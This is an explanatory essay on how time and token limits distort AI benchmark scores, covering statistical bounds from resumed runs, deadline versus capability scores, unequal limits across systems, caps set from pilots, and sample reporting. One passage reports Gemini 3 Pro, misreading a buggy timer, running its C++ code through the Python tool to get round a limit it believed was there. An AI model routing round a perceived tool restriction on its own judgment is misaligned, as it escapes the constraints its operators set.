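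The repeats made the probe look larger than it was. Four responses to one question tend to have similar lengths, so the probe had closer to eight independent observations than 32. With n = 8, the bound is 31%, which is high enough to allow for the true figure. More responses per question wouldn't have helped, because they would have covered the same eight questions.

In a time-limit probe, ten failed runs on a single task limit the model's success rate on that task to 26%. They say almost nothing about the other cut-off tasks, because for those the evaluator has one observation, and the bound for n = 1 is 95%. In between, statisticians often approximate the number of independent observations as

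n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs on each of two tasks and a correlation of 0.5, ten runs are worth about 3.3, and the bound rises from 26% to 59%. Ten runs on ten tasks are therefore much better for bounding a score than ten runs on two.

Runs can also be related in ways that a task list doesn't show. The 12 tasks in Arjmandi's probe of tool output came from three software projects, seven of them from the same one. Runs by the same model are related too. When *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this, an interval for the share of failures due to time limits widened from 24–28% to 10–45%. For questions that come in related groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian calculation that included the grouping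 gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tested.

### Changed model versions

Uncapped runs of a newer model version can't bound how often the old version would have succeeded. If the provider switched versions after six of ten runs, the evaluator has only six failures from the original model, and the upper bound on its success rate is 39%, not 26%. A success from the new version doesn't support the critic either, since the new version may be better.

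In the conjecture experiment by Jenne and colleagues, the first pass left 118 conjectures unresolved, and the second produced a proposed proof or counterexample for 26 of them. The second pass used a stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro instead of GPT-5.6 Sol), gave it the earlier attempt, and removed web search. Any of these changes could explain the gain, so the experiment doesn't show that more compute alone would produce a proposed solution for about a fifth of failures.

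### Probes that were themselves stopped

If the evaluator stops the uncapped runs after six hours, the bound holds only up to six hours. From ten failures, the evaluator can conclude only that at most six of the 30 cut-off runs would have succeeded within six hours. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise says that when researchers report no side effects in a medical trial, readers should ask how many patients they studied "and for how long".

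A score of zero can disappear when the token cap is raised modestly. Bahuguna capped Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, at 4,096 tokens, and it answered in none of its 32 attempts at eight questions. With 8,192 tokens, it answered in 59% of attempts. The zero correctly measured what the model could do within 4,096 tokens, but it was no guide to what the model would do with twice as many.

A critic can use this limitation to argue that the runs would have succeeded eventually, but not that they were about to succeed at minute 30.

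Resumed runs that stop before they succeed or fail need more care. Suppose eight of the ten resumed runs fail and the other two lose their connection at minute 35. The evaluator doesn't know how those two would have ended, so the safe approach is to count both as successes. Up to 13 of the 30 cut-off runs could then be successes, and the highest plausible score rises from 23% to 26.5%. Dropping the two runs and treating the probe as eight failures gives 24%, but this assumes that the lost connections had nothing to do with how the runs would have ended. That is doubtful, since longer runs have more time to lose a connection.

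### How many runs an accuracy estimate needs

To estimate accuracy without a time limit, the evaluator needs far more runs than a typical probe contains. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of an observed accuracy as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% interval of ±m, this means

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| Margin of error | Runs needed if accuracy is near 50% | Runs needed if accuracy is near 20% |
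|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 |

Each run has to be on a different task, drawn at random from the kind in question. The smaller figures are slightly optimistic because the formula is approximate. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

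Comparing two models with similar success rates takes more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 20% and 22.5%, an evaluator would need about 4,200 tasks for each model if the models attempted separate sets. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this number, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both.

The cost rises in proportion. At up to $6.40 for each GPT-6 Astra response, 385 of them would cost up to $2,464.

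An evaluator who only wants the score on the original 200 tasks can use less compute by resuming the 30 cut-off runs and letting them finish. If the limit did nothing except stop runs, the 170 finished runs would have ended the same way without it, so they don't need to be repeated. Resuming all 30 also avoids having to estimate the missing part of the score from a sample. If four succeed, the score without the limit is 44/200, or 22%.

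## Choosing a limit and reporting its effect

Before choosing a time limit, the evaluator has to decide what the score should measure. If it should measure what a model can do, the limit should be long enough that it rarely stops a run that would have succeeded. The limit can also be part of the task, in which case the score measures what the model does before a deadline and a late success counts as a failure.

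### Capability scores and deadline scores

*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* gives an example of a deadline score. The study tested small models inside a product whose agent works on a user's database, and the product stops every run after 450 seconds. On one type of task, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in runs of 443 and 444 seconds but failed when it reached the deadline. The researchers thought a longer deadline would probably fix this, but they kept the 450 seconds because users get no more than that.

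That was the right choice for finding out which models people could actually use, but the result also depends on the computer. The local models all ran on one laptop with 64 GB of memory. A 443-second run would take 452 seconds on a machine 2% slower, and would fail.

Memory affected the results even more. One 7.1 GB model took up 51 GB because the software reserved space for its entire context window. With memory reserved this way, a smaller model failed all five attempts at a planning task, each time at the 90-second limit for a single turn, and the log looked the same as that of a model that can't plan. When the researchers capped the context window at 32,768 tokens, the smaller model succeeded in all five attempts.

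A limit that exists only in the evaluation is harder to defend. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. MathArena once allowed 20 tool calls per problem on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming puzzles. That was plenty for the models of September 2025, but a few months later a user pointed out that some open models probably needed more. With 200 calls, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The old limit was fair in that every model had the same one, but it tested whether models could solve the puzzles within 20 calls, which was not the purpose of the evaluation.

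### When the late answers are the valuable ones

Deadlines can remove the most useful answers. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated a laboratory where a model must accept or reject a sample before the next step begins. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, and accepting a bad one loses one. A "reject" answer adds nothing, because the system would have rejected the sample without it.

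When time didn't matter, reasoning cut Claude Haiku 5.5's average loss relative to the best possible decision from 0.268 to 0.057 points. In a separate experiment with a 2.1-second deadline, reasoning delivered less than half the value of answering directly. Late answers would have gained about 0.25 points on average over rejecting the sample, compared with 0.05 for answers that arrived in time. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have gained 0.53, but none met the deadline.

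An evaluator who measures speed and quality separately will miss this. Suppose that half of the answers arrive in time and the average answer gains 0.2 points. Multiplying the two predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision. But if on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones would have gained 0.35, the system really gains only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If all answers are valid, the error is

t × (1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers),

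where t is the share that arrive in time. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. In the 2.1-second experiment, the separate measures predicted about twice the value that reasoning delivered. A smaller repeat found a similar error in the comparison between the two modes, but reasoning didn't clearly do worse than direct answers there.

In Chen's mathematics data, late answers were more often wrong, so the error can go in either direction. Barazandeh and colleagues recommend recording each answer's value together with its arrival time and scoring the action the system actually takes.

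Evaluators also have to measure the score under a realistic server load. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to one graphics processor from 8 to 56, the processor's total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

### A curve instead of a single score

For a capability score, an evaluator can report accuracy at many limits instead of one, as the AI Security Institute did in its budget sweep. In version B of the invented evaluation, the results would show 13.5% of tasks solved at 20 minutes and 20% at 30. Someone with a 20-minute deadline can use the first figure, and the results also show that accuracy was still rising at the end. The evaluator should also give the share of runs still unfinished at each limit (29% and 15% here), because it shows how much a longer limit could still change the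 score.

MathArena plots accuracy against cost, with one point per model. GPT-6.1 Sol has an expected score of 80.6% at $1.07 per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 75.3% at $3.92. This helps someone choose between the two at those settings, but it doesn't show whether either would improve with a larger budget.

Like any re-scoring, a curve ends at the largest budget tested, and its earlier points are only approximate if the model knew its limit.

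### Time or tokens

A deadline score needs a limit in seconds because the user experiences elapsed time. For a capability score, a token cap is usually better because it doesn't change with server load. The evaluator can add a generous time limit to catch hung connections, and log which limit ended each run.

Agents complicate this because their tools take time without producing tokens. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the total time of a run as the sum of generation time and tool time over all rounds. Suppose a small model takes 5 seconds to write each action and a large one takes 20. If tools respond instantly, the small model gets 360 rounds in 30 minutes and the large one gets 90. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, the small model gets 32 rounds and the large one gets 25, so the small model loses most of its advantage.

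Ma and colleagues found that which model does best under a time limit can depend on the length of delays. They gave Qwen3 models of different sizes text adventure games with artificial delays. With no delay and a budget of roughly one to two minutes, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion ones on the game Detective. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best on all four games. A time-limited comparison of agents therefore needs tools that run at the same speed as the ones users will have.

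### Equal limits with unequal effects

Giving every system the same limit seems fair, but the same limit may never affect one system and stop another a third of the time. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MATHLIBPR*, asked AI systems whether proposed additions to Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, were ready to be accepted. The time limits differed:

| System | Limit | What happened with the most context |
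|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 900 seconds | No completed run took more than 300 seconds; accuracy 52.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 300 seconds | 35.8% of outputs ran over the limit; accuracy 25.0% |
| Models without an agent harness | 180 seconds per request | Accuracy between 1.0% and 36.0%, on a larger set of tasks |

We can't tell from the published results whether Claude Code or Codex is better at the task. Claude Code scored far below Codex, and worse than a coin toss, because timeouts and badly formatted answers counted as errors. If every output that timed out had been correct, its accuracy would have been about 61%, higher than Codex's. If those outputs had been correct as often as its valid ones (44%), its accuracy would have been about 41%, still below Codex's.

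A limit of 900 seconds for both Claude Code and Codex would have been much more informative. Limiting both to 300 seconds would have left their scores unchanged, because Codex finished within that time anyway. Xie and colleagues say they chose 300 seconds for Claude Code to save compute, which is a legitimate reason, but Claude Code's score therefore partly reflects the deadline. Another important difference is that Codex ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", which may be why it was so quick.

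For a capability comparison, it is better to choose a limit that rarely stops any system. If that costs too much, the evaluator should report, for each system, how many runs the limit stopped and what the score would have been if those runs had all succeeded.

### Setting a cap from pilot runs

An evaluator can set the limit by running a small pilot and measuring how long correct answers take. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, used such a rule in a comparison of two ways to train a small model on counting problems. Before training, Chaudhry collected 4,000 answers with a provisional cap of 4,096 tokens and sorted the 998 correct ones into eight groups by type of problem. The rule was to take the 99th percentile of length in each group, multiply the largest by 1.25, and round up to a multiple of 256:

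1.25 × 3,477.9 = 4,347.4, which rounds up to 4,352 tokens.

The rule uses only correct answers, so a model that gets stuck in loops doesn't raise the cap. But the group that determined the cap contained only 103 correct answers, so its 99th percentile depends on the longest one or two. The pilot also counted any answer that hit the provisional cap of 4,096 tokens as wrong, so it could not detect longer successes, and the final cap could not have exceeded 5,120 tokens however long the model needed. The provisional cap should therefore be several times longer than the evaluator expects to need.

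In the invented evaluation, the same rule gives a limit of at most 37.5 minutes, because every correct run ended within 30 minutes. In version A, where the last correct answer came by minute 25, it gives at most about 31 minutes, so the existing limit was about right. In version B, six of the 40 correct answers came in the last five minutes, so the evaluator needs a new pilot with a longer limit.

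Chaudhry's cap suited the original model reasonably well, stopping 4.3% of its answers on the main test. But one of the training methods, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, made the model write longer answers. The other, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), trains the model on its own correct answers and did not have this effect. This is what happened when both methods used the same selected set of problems:

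| | Main test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| RFT answers stopped by the cap | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| GRPO answers stopped by the cap | 7.6% | 34.8% |
| GRPO's lead with the original cap | 10.9 points | 3.0 points |
| GRPO's lead with twice the cap | 15.0 points | 11.5 points |

On the harder test, the cap hid most of GRPO's advantage, and even the doubled cap cut off 11–31% of its answers, depending on the training run. A pilot should therefore include the hardest tasks and the systems that write the most. If those systems don't exist yet, the evaluator should repeat the pilot when they do.

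Chaudhry also decided in advance to flag any training run in which the cap stopped more than 5% of answers on the main test. All the GRPO runs in the table exceeded this threshold. Chaudhry then re-scored the comparison in the way least favourable to GRPO, counting all its stopped answers as wrong and all of RFT's as correct, and GRPO still led by 7.8 points on the main test. This check is more useful than the 5% threshold, because 5% of answers can reverse a two-point lead but not a ten-point lead.

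A high cap-hit rate sometimes means that a setting is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 often reached 128,000 tokens, the most its provider allowed, on one of MathArena's harder benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues eventually found that the model needed a parameter that the software warned was outdated. With that parameter on, the model rarely hit the maximum and scored much higher.

### Telling the model its deadline

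An evaluation of work under a deadline should tell the model the deadline if users would. Since August 2026, two of MathArena's benchmarks have given the model its time limit in hours, its start time and its exact deadline. The prompt also includes instructions for checking the clock and the warning "Exceeding the time limit counts as incorrect." If a run reaches its cost limit before the deadline, the harness sends a second message asking the model for its best answer within a set number of minutes.

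This second message lets the model submit work that a hard stop would discard. The harness should record which answers came after it, because these forced answers may understate what the model would have achieved with more time.

A hard stop can lower a model's score especially sharply when the scoring rewards honesty. On one of the two benchmarks, BrokenArXiv, the model is asked to prove a false statement. It gets three points for saying that the statement is false and two for admitting that it has no proof. A response that is cut off gets zero, the same as a bogus proof, so a model that runs out of time scores lower than one that immediately admits it has no proof.

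The tool that runs a model's code also has to report running times correctly. Because of a bug, MathArena's code tool reported that C++ programs had taken almost no time, even when they had run for the full two minutes allowed. Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the tool was stopping its programs after less than a second, so it started running its C++ code through the Python tool instead. The bug affected only a few outputs.

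Models have not been good at pacing themselves. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called Timely-Eval, in which the model can check a timer and late answers count as wrong. For its mathematics and science questions, they first measured how long each model normally takes, then set budgets of 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 times that baseline. Every model scored well below its usual level. Some of this drop is expected, since a model working at its normal pace will miss many deadlines at the 0.75 budget. But Qwen3-14B averaged only 21% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, so guessing immediately would have scored higher.

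These were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. Pacing can probably also be trained. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with no reward for late answers and a bonus for using more of the available time. It scored 49.5% on the same test, compared with 37.5% for Qwen3-8B. But it had also learned from a million solutions by a much larger model, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning.

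For a capability score, it is usually better to set a limit long enough that it rarely matters and to leave it out of the prompt. Otherwise the score also measures how well the model plans its time, and Wu and colleagues found that some models give up early under time pressure. If the prompt does state a limit, the report should quote it.

### Saving compute without cutting runs short

An evaluator who can't give every task a long run can use fewer tasks. With 6,000 minutes in total, the invented evaluation could give 200 tasks 30 minutes each or 100 tasks an hour each. At an accuracy of 20%, halving the number of tasks raises the standard error from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. The evaluator can calculate and report this loss of precision, but can't do the same for the error from a limit that is too short, because nobody knows how the stopped runs would have ended.

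An evaluator can also stop the whole evaluation early, once the results are clear enough. To keep this fair, the evaluator should put the tasks in random order and let every run that has started finish. Otherwise the slow runs will be missing, as they probably were when Arjmandi's experiment paused. The stopping rule also has to allow for repeated checks. If the evaluator checks an ordinary 95% interval after every 20 tasks and stops as soon as the interval excludes the rival's score, the chance of a false result is well above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for one to occur by chance.

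### A model paragraph

For version B of the invented evaluation, the report could read:

> We gave the model one run at each of 200 tasks to measure how many it can solve. The harness stopped each run after 30 minutes, or about 72,000 tokens at the observed speed of 40 tokens a second. The prompt did not mention this limit. The model solved 40 tasks (20%) and gave a wrong answer on 130. The time limit stopped the other 30 runs, and no run hit any other limit. Six of the 40 successes came in the last five minutes, so accuracy was still rising. If all 30 stopped runs had succeeded, the score would have been 35%. We drew ten of the 30 at random and resumed them from their saved text for up to 60 more minutes. Seven gave a wrong answer and three were still unfinished. At the 95% level, at most six of the 30 would have succeeded with the extra 60 minutes, for a score of at most 23%. We conclude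 that the model would fail most of the 30 tasks even with a 90-minute limit. A rival model solved 45 tasks under the same 30-minute limit, which stopped 12 of its runs. Because the first model could have reached 46, we do not claim that the rival is better. We have published the full output of every run, including the resumed ones.

The paragraph lets the critic recalculate the bounds or dispute the choice of 60 minutes. It also shows where a little more compute would help most, since the model could at most have tied with its rival if an eleventh resumed run had also failed.

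### Questions for a reviewer

- Is the conclusion about what the model can do, or about what it does before a deadline that users really face?
- How many runs did each limit stop, for each model separately?
- Would the conclusion change if all of those runs had succeeded?
- How did the evaluator choose the limit, and did the pilot include the hardest tasks and the slowest models?
- What did the prompt tell the model about its limit?
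- Did the evaluator look for a finished answer in the output of stopped runs before counting them as failures?
- Did the harness rerun any failed attempts, and did every model get the same number?
- If the evaluator ran an uncapped probe, who or what picked the tasks, and how many of the runs lasted past the old limit?
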